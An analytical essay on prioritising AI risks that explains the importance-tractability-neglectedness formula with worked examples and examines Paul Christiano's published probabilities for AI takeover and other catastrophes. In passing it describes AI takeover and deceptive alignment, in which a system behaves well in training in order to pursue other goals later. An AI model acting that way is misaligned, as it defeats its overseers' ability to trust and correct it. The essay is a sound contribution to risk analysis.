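# Confusing how neglected an AI risk is with how likely it is

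## Probability, share of harm and the value of extra effort

Researchers who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe often divide it by cause. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems that do not share human goals gain lasting control over the world. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause catastrophic harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain extreme, unchecked power over everyone else. Most lists also include a category for other causes, such as a war between states racing to build AI. The worst outcome in each case is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value.

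Someone comparing AI risks may want to know how much harm to expect from each, or how much good one more researcher, official or donor could do by working on it. The answers can rank the risks in opposite orders, because many people may already be working on a probable danger and almost nobody on a less probable one. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* points out that funding and researchers are scarce and that trade-offs among AI safety problems are unavoidable, so the choice of where to work matters. People who confuse the two questions may conclude that a risk is likely because it is neglected, or that the next recruit should work on a risk because it is likely.

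Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. A catastrophe that has a 10% probability and would kill one billion people has an expected harm of 100 million deaths. A risk's share of expected harm is its expected harm divided by the total for all the risks under consideration. Marginal value is the good done by one more person or dollar, given the work already under way. Because expected harm measures the size of the whole danger rather than the change one addition would make, someone could know the expected harm of every risk exactly and still not know where an extra person or dollar would do the most good.

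*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes 8% of the world's ill-health to cancer and 2.7% to malaria, which makes cancer the bigger problem. It also describes the mass immunisation of children as extremely effective but an unlikely top choice for a new donor, because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously.

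### The three-factor formula

Holden Karnofsky devised the first version of a method for such comparisons around 2013, at the grant-research project that later became Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours took up. It has three factors:

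- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra person or dollar, which is marginal value. "% of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "% increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness in this sense is only a percentage. One newcomer adds 0.1% to a field of 1,000 people and 2% to a field of 50. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) notes that in everyday speech the word often means that a cause receives less than it should, or that other funders value its results too little. Unlike the percentage, those meanings include a judgment about where resources should go.

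In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived the formula by asking what a funder gains by spending an extra dollar on a research problem today rather than investing it and spending it next year. He assumed that the dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is total spending on the problem so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the dollar is worth kB/z. He observed that B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He had not been trying to reproduce these three factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they are sound.

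Cotton-Barratt's model also puts a number on tractability, the hardest of the three factors to judge. If people think a problem has probability p of being solved by the time total spending rises from its current level z to some level y, and have no idea where in that range the solution lies, then k equals p divided by the natural logarithm of y/z. For a field that other funders also support, he replaces total past spending with current annual spending and gets a similar formula. He takes nuclear fusion as an example, and assumes annual spending of 5 billion dollars, an annual benefit of 1,000 billion dollars from success, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times the resources it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so an extra dollar returns 1,000 × 0.5 / (5 × 4.6), or about 22 dollars. If the even chance came only after 10,000 times the resources,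 the return would halve to about 11 dollars. Because of the logarithm, even a huge error about difficulty changes the return much less than proportionally, so Cotton-Barratt suggests that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, as long as the problem is plausibly soluble at all.

### Two risks with invented numbers

Suppose that a misaligned takeover has a 15% probability and 1,000 people working to prevent it, while power concentration has a 10% probability and 50 people. Suppose also that the two outcomes would be equally bad and that, for each, 1% more resources removes 0.1% of the risk. These numbers are invented for illustration.

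| | Misaligned takeover | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 10% |
| Share of expected harm | 60% | 40% |
| People at work | 1,000 | 50 |
| Increase in resources from one more person | 0.1% | 2% |
| Risk removed by one more person (percentage points) | 0.0015 | 0.02 |

Because the outcomes are equally bad, takeover's share of expected harm is 15 out of 25 and power concentration's is 10 out of 25. For the last row, one more person adds 0.1% to the takeover field, which removes 0.01% of a 15% risk, or 0.0015 percentage points. One more person adds 2% to the power-concentration field, which removes 0.2% of a 10% risk, or 0.02 points. The extra person therefore removes about 13 times as much risk in power concentration, although takeover carries most of the expected harm. That factor is the twentyfold difference in field size multiplied by two-thirds, the ratio of the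 probabilities. If power concentration were also only half as bad as takeover, takeover's share of expected harm would rise to 75%, and an extra person would reduce expected harm a little under seven times as much in power concentration as in takeover.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the two problems are equally tractable. If a 1% increase in resources removed more than 13 times as large a fraction of the takeover problem as of the power concentration problem, the next person should join the larger field instead. That might happen, for example, if laboratories could fix the technical faults behind a takeover but nobody could restrain a government determined to seize power.

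Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives reasons to think a thirteenfold difference in tractability is large but possible. Kwa starts from a baseline problem where doubling the resources solves 10% of it. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few problems that easy remain unsolved. If each doubling solves the same fraction, a problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources to get 10% of the way, and Kwa thinks most problems solvable in principle would yield more than that. He therefore expects most candidates to fall within a hundredfold range, and a thirteenfold difference would span more than half of that range on a logarithmic scale. Kwa lists exceptions, including problems that nobody has any plan for attacking, and some people would put certain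 AI risks in that class.

80,000 Hours' own scoring system supports similar caution. It rates each factor on a scale where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points or more between totals as reasonably trustworthy, and a gap of three or less as nearer to a close call. The invented thirteenfold advantage comes to a little over two points, so by that rule a reader should not rely on it much without knowing more about tractability.

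A risk's probability cannot be worked out from its priority. Suppose a risk has a probability of 1% and only 5 people working on it, and is as bad and as tractable as the others. One more person adds 20% to the field, which removes 2% of the 1% risk, or 0.02 percentage points, the same reduction as for power concentration. A 20% risk with 100 people working on it gives the same result. An adviser who ranks all three equally has expressed a view about the ratio of probability to people, so a listener who hears only the ranking cannot tell whether the danger is 1% or 20%. If the risks may also differ in badness or tractability, the listener can infer even less about the probability.

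The value of one more person also depends on how an analyst divides the risks. Suppose power concentration is split into two risks of 5% each, with 45 of the 50 people working on military coups and 5 on takeovers by companies. One more person working on corporate takeovers then removes 0.1 points, five times the figure for the undivided risk, although only the labels have changed. The finer division may reveal a real opportunity, but it can also make a narrow topic look better than it is when compared with a broad one. For that reason, 80,000 Hours urges people to fix the scope of a problem before scoring it and to use the same scope for its size and for the count of people. An analyst who counted every kind of takeover in the 15% but only the 100 people in one branch of takeover research would make one more person look ten times as useful as the example implies.

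### Risk as a curve that falls with effort

A graph can show how these quantities are related, with the total effort devoted to preventing a catastrophe on the horizontal axis and the probability of the catastrophe on the vertical axis. If the effort helps, the curve falls from left to right. Its height at zero effort is the no-effort risk, the probability of a catastrophe if nobody tried to prevent it. Its height at the amount of effort people actually expect is the residual risk. Neglectedness corresponds to position along the horizontal axis, with the most neglected risks furthest to the left. Marginal value is the steepness of the curve at the expected effort, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be.

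In symbols, let R(E) be the probability at effort E. If 1% more effort removes a fraction t of 1% of the risk, then

> steepness of the curve at E = t × R(E) / E

For takeover, t is 0.1, R(E) is 0.15 and E is 1,000, which gives 0.000015 per person, the same 0.0015 percentage points as before. Two curves can have the same height but different slopes, or the same slope but different heights, so knowing a risk's probability gives us only the height, R(E), and not the slope.

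A risk's probability does depend on how much effort goes into preventing it, so neglect and probability are not entirely separate. Suppose that the number of people working on takeover fell from 1,000 to 500 while the tractability stayed the same. With these invented numbers, the probability would rise only from 15% to about 16%, while the value of one more person would roughly double. The probability would rise more for a more tractable risk, because if prevention works well, its absence is a good reason to expect disaster. Someone can therefore soundly infer a higher residual risk from neglect, but only by estimating how much the missing work would have achieved.

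An unlabelled probability could mean either the no-effort risk, which supposes that nobody intervenes, or the residual risk, which remains after expected safety work. Two researchers who agree about everything might put takeover at 40% and 15%, because the first is giving the no-effort risk and the second is accounting for the safety work they both expect. A forecast of what will happen should use the residual risk. The no-effort risk can badly mislead someone deciding where to work, since existing efforts may already have removed most of it. 80,000 Hours defines tractability by the share of the *remaining* problem that doubling the effort would solve, so its calculation depends on the residual risk.

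The expected effort also includes work that nobody has done yet. A field of 50 people today may have 5,000 in ten years, and a person who joins now adds to the total work done over that whole period. 80,000 Hours says it has no general solution to this difficulty, and advises people to consider how resources will change and to avoid extreme scores for neglectedness. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) prefers, other things equal, earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, returns to extra work diminish, and more people will probably take up the later risks in the meantime. A risk that is unlikely to occur this decade could therefore deserve a person's effort ahead of a more probable one that lies further off.

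### When risks overlap

The 60% and 40% shares rest on the simplifying assumption that takeover and power concentration cannot both occur. If they are instead independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, so the total risk is 23.5% rather than 25%. Removing takeover alone would leave the 10% risk of power concentration, a reduction of 13.5 points rather than 15. Removing power concentration alone would reduce the total by 8.5 points rather than 10. The 1.5-point difference in each case is the chance that both would occur, and preventing the harm in those futures would require removing both.

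The correction only slightly lowers a worker's advantage in the smaller field, from about 13.3 to 12.6. Real risks may also depend on each other. AI that reliably obeys its owners is less likely to seize control for itself but more useful to an owner who wants to seize control, so work that reduces the risk of AI takeover might somewhat increase the risk of power concentration. The percentages in a breakdown of AI risk are therefore best read as approximate, even if the underlying probabilities are correct.

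### Disputes over neglectedness

The example assumed that 1% more resources removes the same fraction of either risk, which gives a newcomer more influence in the smaller field. This assumption implies diminishing returns, with each added person doing less than the one before. In *Against neglectedness*, Sasha Cooper (2017) argues that returns need not diminish. A growing field may enjoy economies of scale, and early work may consist of finding good opportunities, so that later recruits achieve more. People may also fail to take the best opportunities first. As an example, Cooper counted 76 British animal charities in a Wikipedia list and found only 4 that seemed to focus on factory farming, which Cooper expects most effective altruists to regard as the most important near-term cause in that area. Donny Feng similarly argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then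 fast, then slow again, and gives solar energy as an example.

The comparison depends heavily on how progress grows with effort. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort achieves the same amount, the effect of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, and power concentration has the 13 to 1 advantage in the invented example. If progress grew with the square root of effort, the twentyfold difference in the number of people would make one more person only about 4.5 times as effective in the smaller field, and the advantage would shrink to 3 to 1. If each person removed the same fraction of the risk regardless of how many others were working on it, neglect would make no difference, and takeover would have the advantage by 1.5 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities.

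Defenders of the formula have two replies, one of which is mathematical. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025), a draft forum post, points out that the three factors restate the chain rule of calculus, by which a rate of change can be split into a product of intermediate rates. The product therefore gives the right marginal value whether returns diminish, grow or stay constant. This is correct, but the dispute then becomes one about tractability, which may vary with the size of the field. Anyone who judges two risks to be about equally tractable and therefore chooses the smaller field is again assuming diminishing returns.

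The empirical reply is that logarithmic returns are a good first guess. Cotton-Barratt proposes this as a "law" for fields that contain many different problems, though he means it only as a rough approximation. He considers a field whose problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution would do. He shows that if people solve the easiest problems first, the problems that are ten times harder offer about the same total benefit but take ten times the effort. He reaches similar results for people who choose problems perfectly and for people who work on all of them at once. As evidence, he cites new drug approvals in the United States, which have kept a roughly steady yearly pace while research spending has grown exponentially, although he grants that other causes may contribute.

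The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found that the number of first-rate contributors grows logarithmically in mature fields and as a square root in young ones. The number of such contributors may be a poor measure of progress. Still, if work on a new AI risk resembles a young science, the 3 to 1 figure may be more accurate than the 13 to 1.

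Cooper raises a harder case, in which nearly all the value comes from completing the work. A vaccine that almost works saves few people, and an AI system whose goals are almost right might still cause a catastrophe. Every hour of necessary work is then equally valuable, whether it comes early or late. The natural reply is that if nobody knows how much work a solution needs, each additional hour has some chance of being the decisive one, and 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. Cotton-Barratt's derivation assumes this kind of uncertainty, so it is less convincing when people know roughly what a solution requires. A commenter under Kwa's post argues that, at the start of the pandemic, raising spending on COVID-19 vaccines from 1 million to 2 million dollars could not have supplied billions of people, but raising it from 100 billion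 to 200 billion would have made an appreciable difference.

A field can also have too few people in it for a newcomer to accomplish much. The forum author saulius (2020) argues this in *A cause can be too neglected*. He had found animal welfare problems that almost nobody seemed to be working on, such as the breeding of rodents as food for pet snakes, and had first counted this as an advantage. But a newcomer to such a field has no earlier research to build on and probably has to start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner. Cooper notes that the formula also breaks down when a field is empty, because the first person to join raises its resources by an infinite percentage. 80,000 Hours handles this by assuming that every problem already attracts at least a million dollars unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

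One reply, from the discussion under *A cause can be too neglected*, is to ask what an investment of a particular size would achieve, rather than what one person would. A team of twenty could cover set-up costs that a single researcher might never get past. For the risk with 5 workers in the invented example, the 0.02 points could therefore overstate what the sixth person would add and understate what a well-funded group would add per person.

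Neglect may also be a bad sign, because people sometimes avoid a problem after looking and finding nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only where others have ignored a problem for bad reasons. It thinks bad reasons are common, because society undervalues some interests, above all those of future generations, and because early work in an unexplored field has the added value of showing whether the problem is easier than people supposed.

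Head counts can also mislead because fields need both money and people. In the comments on Cooper's essay, a reply on behalf of 80,000 Hours suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. On that measure, more funding can make a field a better place for a person to work. If donors quadrupled the funding for takeover research while the number of researchers stayed at 1,000, an additional researcher would add twice as much to the field's effective resources as before.

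The most basic objection to neglectedness is that it is redundant. Cooper says that because the formula's intermediate terms cancel, one could insert any quantity, even the number of dragons in a fantasy novel, and then cancel it out again. Likewise, once someone knows the curve's slope at the current level of effort, the number of people already at work adds no information about what the next person will achieve. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) partly adopt this view in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work affects the value of more work. This factor also suits problems with constant or increasing returns.

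80,000 Hours answers that the slope is hard to estimate directly, so people need to split it into parts they can estimate one at a time. Kwa grants in the comments on his post that the choice of factors is mathematically arbitrary, but he defends these three because each has an intuitive meaning. An analyst can count the people who study power concentration, and form some view of how bad it would be, long before anyone can measure how much one more person would reduce its probability. The head count is therefore evidence about an unknown slope, and a good study of what particular projects achieve should override it.

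## Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate probability estimates for several AI catastrophes. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026.

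People often asked Paul Christiano for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. He answered in a short post about his views on "doom", the field's loose word for such outcomes. He explained in the comments that he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen some people misinterpret them.

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care much about helping, whether or not anyone dies. The 22% was made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a case in which those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that take over later. He also gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that can make human labour obsolete. This was made up of 11% for deaths from takeover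 and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism.

His broadest estimate was a 46% probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within those ten years. This is the sum of the 15% for human-built AI, the 7%, the 9%, and a further 15% for other failures during a period of rapid technological change. His examples of these failures were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

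| Outcome | Probability | Share of the 46%, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI that humans build | 15% | 33% |
| Takeover by AI that other AI builds later | 7% | 15% |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | 33% |

Takeover of either kind therefore makes up a little under half of the total (22 out of 46), and takeover by human-built AI makes up about a third. Each share is the probability that a scenario was the cause, assuming that the catastrophe has happened. Christiano did not give separate estimates for misuse or power concentration. Terrorism falls under the 9%, and a dystopia run by a small group would presumably fall under the last 15%, but he did not say how much of either figure they make up.

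The percentages also don't give shares of expected harm, because Christiano did not rate how bad each outcome would be. He thought a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. Takeover would account for 31% of the expected harm if it were, on average, half as bad as the other outcomes, and 65% if it were twice as bad. Someone who cared only about whether most people die soon would attribute 11 of the 20 percentage points of risk, or 55%, to takeover.

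Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having 0.5 significant figures. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually because the numbers express his belief imprecisely, not because he has learned anything. Moving from 50% to 66% roughly doubles the odds, and moving to 33% roughly halves them. Equivalent changes would put his 22% for takeover anywhere from 12% to 36%. With the other 24 points held fixed, takeover's share of the total would range from about a third to 60%, so "a little under half" is correct arithmetic but only a rough estimate.

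The share also depends on how likely other kinds of doom seem. One commenter sketched estimates of 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind, and 33% for outcomes outside the commenter's categories. The takeover figure is almost the same as Christiano's, but takeover makes up 77% of the commenter's total for doom, compared with 48% of Christiano's. The commenter said the main difference was being more sceptical about other disasters, because the world seemed hard to derail. Christiano replied that he thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures.

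### Unequal amounts of thought

Christiano wrote that only one of his guesses, the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, had much to do with his day job. He said he had thought about the other questions only a bit, in passing. He did not recommend deferring to the 15%, and definitely not to the other guesses.

Christiano admitted only that he has thought about one number more than the others. This makes the others less reliable, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. His remark doesn't imply that the 15% is inflated, though a sceptic might take it as a confession that he rates takeover highly because he works on it.

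The remark weakens the shares even for a reader who fully accepts the 15%. If more study of dystopias and unwise commitments raised the last line of the table from 15% to 30%, the total would rise to 61% and takeover's share would fall to 36%, even though nobody had learned anything about takeover. If study instead reduced that line to 5%, takeover's share would rise to 61%. Any claim that takeover accounts for most or least of the danger therefore relies heavily on the estimates Christiano had thought about least.

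Specialisation could still bias a forecaster. Someone who spends years imagining one disaster may come to find it too believable, or may learn of obstacles to it that outsiders miss. People who already think takeover is likely are probably more willing to take jobs preventing it, so their estimates would be higher than average even if the work never changed their minds. Christiano's figures are weak evidence against a strong bias towards his speciality, since 31 of the 46 points fall on outcomes he doesn't work on. They cannot rule one out, because all four estimates might be too high.

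His choice of work did not depend closely on these probabilities. In another comment he said that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that the answer makes little difference to his personal priorities, because a world where AI systems care little about humans looks bad for humans either way. He has also judged his own project's prospects separately from the danger. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said in October 2026 that the Alignment Research Center's chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%. That estimate concerns tractability, so it would be just as low if takeover were certain. A project that is unlikely to succeed can still be the best use of a person's time if it might remove a large risk.

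### When neglect properly raises a probability

One reader asked whether the estimates assumed that people would try to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano replied that they were all-things-considered figures, which allow for people doing their best. They are therefore estimates of the risk that remains after those efforts.

He initially suggested that the chance of takeover would be 50% without any policy effort, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He later revised this to about a 50% chance of takeover by AI that humans build if there were no effort to avoid it, compared with his estimate of 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%.

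The gap between 50% and 15% is the best case for letting neglect influence a probability. On these figures, realistic effort removes 35 percentage points, or 70% of the no-effort risk. If only half of the expected effort were made, and each unit of effort removed the same fraction of the remaining risk, the residual risk would be about 27%. A forecaster who learned that governments had abandoned their plans, or that laboratories had closed their safety teams, would therefore be right to raise the estimate. If a second danger also had a no-effort risk of 50% and nobody ever worked on it, its risk would stay at 50%, more than three times the 15% for takeover, entirely because of neglect.

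However, neglect cannot raise a risk above what it would be if nobody tried to prevent it. If a danger would cause a catastrophe in only 5% of futures without any prevention, the risk is still only 5% when nobody works on it. The forecaster therefore needs an argument about what would happen without prevention, which can't come from counting the people working on the problem.

Christiano's 15% already reflects the effort he expected, including any shortage he foresaw. A reader who raises it to 25% because few people work on alignment counts that shortage twice. The higher figure would be reasonable only if the reader expected less effort than Christiano did, and he never stated how much he expected.

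Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. He was somewhat optimistic that firms might deal with the problem to make a good product, or because their employees and leaders had modest concerns. His description of a world without policy effort still allowed developers to sell AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce the law and win wars. He excluded only a wave of new laws against AI and developers turning into paramilitaries. A company that stops its system from lying to customers may be doing safety work or ordinary product development. If such work counts as effort, a world with no effort is more dangerous than one that merely lacks new laws, and the benefit of effort looks larger. Even a precise estimate of that benefit would cover all the expected effort together, so it would be a poor guide to what one more person would add.

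The commenter who had prompted these figures put the probability of disaster above 95%, but under a different condition, that whatever measures people tried had proved insufficient. This can happen in a crowded field as well as an empty one. Apart from cases of luck, the probability of disaster given inadequate prevention is close to 100% almost by definition, so it does not measure the effect of neglect. The commenter was pessimistic because they believed that aligning a superhuman system is much harder than building one, and that a small team will eventually be able to build one in secret. Christiano allowed that someone confident that the problem is real and difficult might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. That increase would also reflect the problem's difficulty, with the size of the field unchanged.

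A reader asked more directly about neglect, wanting to know how much more pessimistic Christiano would become if every alignment researcher left the field tomorrow and nobody replaced them. He answered that his predictions were not very related to any alignment research then under way and mostly expressed uncertainty about how hard the problem is. He did not know whether deceptive alignment occurs, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. He also did not know whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly will do the same on hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI systems will do before they are able to take over. He had little sympathy for confidence in either direction about whether the risk was real and hard to fix.

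This answer can be reconciled with his 35-point gap. The gap reflects everything that firms, governments and the public might do about takeover, whereas the tennis question removes only a small research community. In a simplified model that reproduces both of his estimates, there is a 50% chance that takeover would not happen even if nobody tried to stop it, a 35% chance that it would happen unless people made a realistic effort, and a 15% chance that it would happen despite such an effort. If firms could do most of the necessary work in the 35% of cases where effort matters, losing the specialists would raise the total risk only slightly. On that reading, complacency across society is a good reason to expect a takeover, and a much better one than a shortage of alignment researchers.

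### A neglected opportunity

Christiano's 15% estimate for other ways of ruining the future prompted an exchange in which commenters distinguished the probability of a risk from its priority. One wrote that, since Christiano considered the risk of humanity "going crazy" roughly comparable to the risk of takeover, this neglected subject could be a great opportunity to reduce existential risk if there were any tractable strategies. Another replied that this risk was probably considerably harder to influence because it would arise later, when people already had access to a huge amount of superhuman AI labour.

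The first commenter took Christiano's probability as given and used neglect only to argue that extra work might be valuable. The person who replied disputed the value of that work, not the probability. They could both be right that the risk is 15% and that almost nobody works on it, and still disagree about what the next researcher should work on.

If millions of capable AI systems can study the problem before it becomes urgent, the field may not stay neglected over the period that matters, and one person's present contribution would be a tiny fraction of the total. That contribution could instead matter a lot if early human decisions determine which problems those systems work on. Neither commenter estimated the size of either effect, so the exchange doesn't settle the question of priority. The comparison of probabilities was also loose, because "going crazy" was only one of Christiano's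 examples within the 15%, and he put takeover as a whole at 22%.

### Figures from 2026

Christiano's later estimates are of the risk of takeover within set periods. In September 2026 he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called both figures personal judgments, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. In an interview published on 16 November, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them significantly.

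Christiano's 15% estimates from April 2023 and September 2026 cover different periods. The earlier one covered any takeover by human-built AI before human mental work became obsolete, whenever that happened, while the later one covers three years. In 2023, Christiano expected slower progress. He told Patel in *Paul Christiano* that he saw a 15% chance of very powerful AI arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Multiplying a 15% chance of arrival by a 15% chance of takeover gives a little over 2% for a takeover by 2030. This is a crude calculation because early arrival might make takeover more likely, but it suggests that his near-term estimate has risen about sevenfold. Much of the rise could come from expecting powerful AI sooner.

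His stated reasons fit this explanation. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). According to Infobae, he had also raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to around two-thirds within two months, though he had low confidence in the data.

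Insufficient prevention was also a factor. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. The first statement is about the risk that remains because expected efforts are inadequate. The second is about how much additional effort could help, and it would not follow from the first if he thought nobody could reduce the risk.

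None of the 2026 figures replaces the 9% for other deaths or the 15% for other ruined futures, so combining a new takeover estimate with those old numbers would produce a share based on estimates Christiano never held at the same time.

### One figure without the others

Journalists and readers quoted single numbers both before and after Christiano's 2023 post. Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported that, on the Bankless podcast that year, he put the probability of an AI takeover, with much or most of humanity dead, at roughly 10–20%. His post separates these outcomes, giving a 22% probability to takeover and 11% to takeover that kills most people within ten years. Someone who heard only the podcast figure could not tell which outcome he meant.

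When Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, Tom's Hardware Italia's *La sicurezza dell'IA finisce nelle mani della persona giusta (negli USA)* opened by describing him as having estimated a 50% chance that AI development would end in "disaster". His 10–20% figure for takeover came further down. A reader who stopped early might have concluded that he put the probability of an AI takeover at 50%, more than double his published estimate. One commenter under the 2023 post, whose own figure for existential risk was 80–90%, had made the opposite mistake, thinking that Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%, and was surprised by the 46%.

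People can misuse either number in a debate about priorities. An advocate of alignment research who quotes 46% as the danger from misaligned AI wrongly attributes to takeover 24 percentage points that Christiano assigned to other outcomes. An advocate of neglected risks could correctly say that Christiano places more than half of the danger outside takeover, but would mislead people by omitting his warning that he had only thought about those risks in passing.

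By November 2026, reports of Christiano's estimates differed in their deadlines and conditions. Constantin's headline gave the one-year estimate of about 10%. A day later, EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) led with the three-year figure. Both articles mention the 10%, and the 50% depends on laboratories failing to take proactive steps. The higher figure resembles a statement in Christiano's lecture of 9 November, which Christiano and Wiblin reproduce, that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". Christiano hoped the real probability was much lower, because developers would not build AI that way, but he still called the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses.

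Even a sympathetic account can leave out the condition. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, first described the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. Later in the same introduction, he spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%" to something more tolerable, as though 50% were the current forecast. A listener who took it that way would mistake the risk under reckless development for the risk that remains after expected prevention, and would overestimate how much risk is left for new work to remove.

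## What other researchers say about their focus and their estimates

Christiano's comment about his day job told readers how much thought lay behind each of his numbers. Other researchers have also described how their work, or the work of their field, relates to the risks they worry about. Their statements can be about any of four things:

- what the researcher thinks about most
- where the field should put its effort
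- how much thought lies behind a number
- whether the researcher's work has biased a number

Unless researchers admit to bias, what they say about their focus doesn't show that work on a risk, or neglect of it, has affected their estimate of its probability. A researcher can study AI takeover full-time and still consider it unlikely, or can call for more work on power concentration simply because almost nobody is doing any.

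Clear admissions of bias are hard to find in interviews, podcasts and forum comments from 2021 to 2026. Holden Karnofsky, Benjamin Todd and Andrew Critch have all discussed what they or their field should focus on, and none of them said in those discussions that working on a risk, or finding it neglected, had raised his estimate of it. Their silence is only weak evidence that no bias exists, because people can't easily observe such a bias in themselves, and anyone who noticed it would probably correct the estimate rather than publish it and admit the bias.

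### Statements about focus

In 2021, two years before he published his estimates, Christiano said on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, "I think most often about alignment", but added that AI could go badly in other ways. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, allowing for the chance that alignment succeeds. He called this a minority of the total by which humanity might fall short of its potential.

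When Filan asked about other AI risks, Christiano described two groups. One group would arise because AI speeds everything up. A nuclear war that might otherwise have been hundreds of years away could come within a couple of years, and people living through it might blame AI. Christiano compared this to counting nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution, which he thought would be reasonable. But he said that in some sense these risks were not ours to deal with, because a civilisation run largely by AI systems would face them.

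The other group would arise early in the transition, when people would have to do most of the work because AI systems would not yet be competent enough to help much. In this group, he was most scared that humanity might go wrong in working out what it wants. A society that made this mistake would be content with the result, and nobody outside it could tell it to try again.

Christiano sorted these risks partly by who could usefully work on them, and a person might reasonably leave a very probable danger to better-equipped successors. His remarks about accounting also mean that takeover's share of AI risk depends on what counts as an AI risk. Someone who counts every future war as one will give takeover a smaller share than someone who counts none, even if they both expect the same events.

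Holden Karnofsky, who devised the first version of the three-factor method, surveyed a wider range of problems in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. These included power imbalances between countries or coalitions, the early use of AI for manipulative persuasion, the rights of digital minds, policies that might persist for a very long time, and the speed of change. He thought many aspects of the subject had received almost no attention, but he was still "most focused on the threat of misaligned AI".

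Karnofsky listed his reasons separately, and they correspond roughly to probability, tractability and neglectedness. He thought takeover was a significant risk, and likely if nobody took specific steps to prevent it. He saw real hopes of avoiding it, which would improve as more people understood the danger. And he thought people underrated the risk compared with the simpler aim of having the right country or company build powerful AI first.

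He gave tractability as one reason for ranking some of the other problems lower. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which digital minds should have rights, or which uses of AI should come first, so it is hard to know what to work towards. He had similar doubts about power imbalances. It would help if good decision-makers made the key decisions, but outsiders can rarely identify them, and urging the United States to race ahead might provoke other governments into starting their own projects.

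"Underrated" is an easy word to misread, because people can underrate a danger by giving it too low a probability or too little attention. Karnofsky argued that takeover was likely because developers train AI by trial and error and will sometimes reward behaviour they didn't intend. He did not use the lack of attention as evidence that it was likely.

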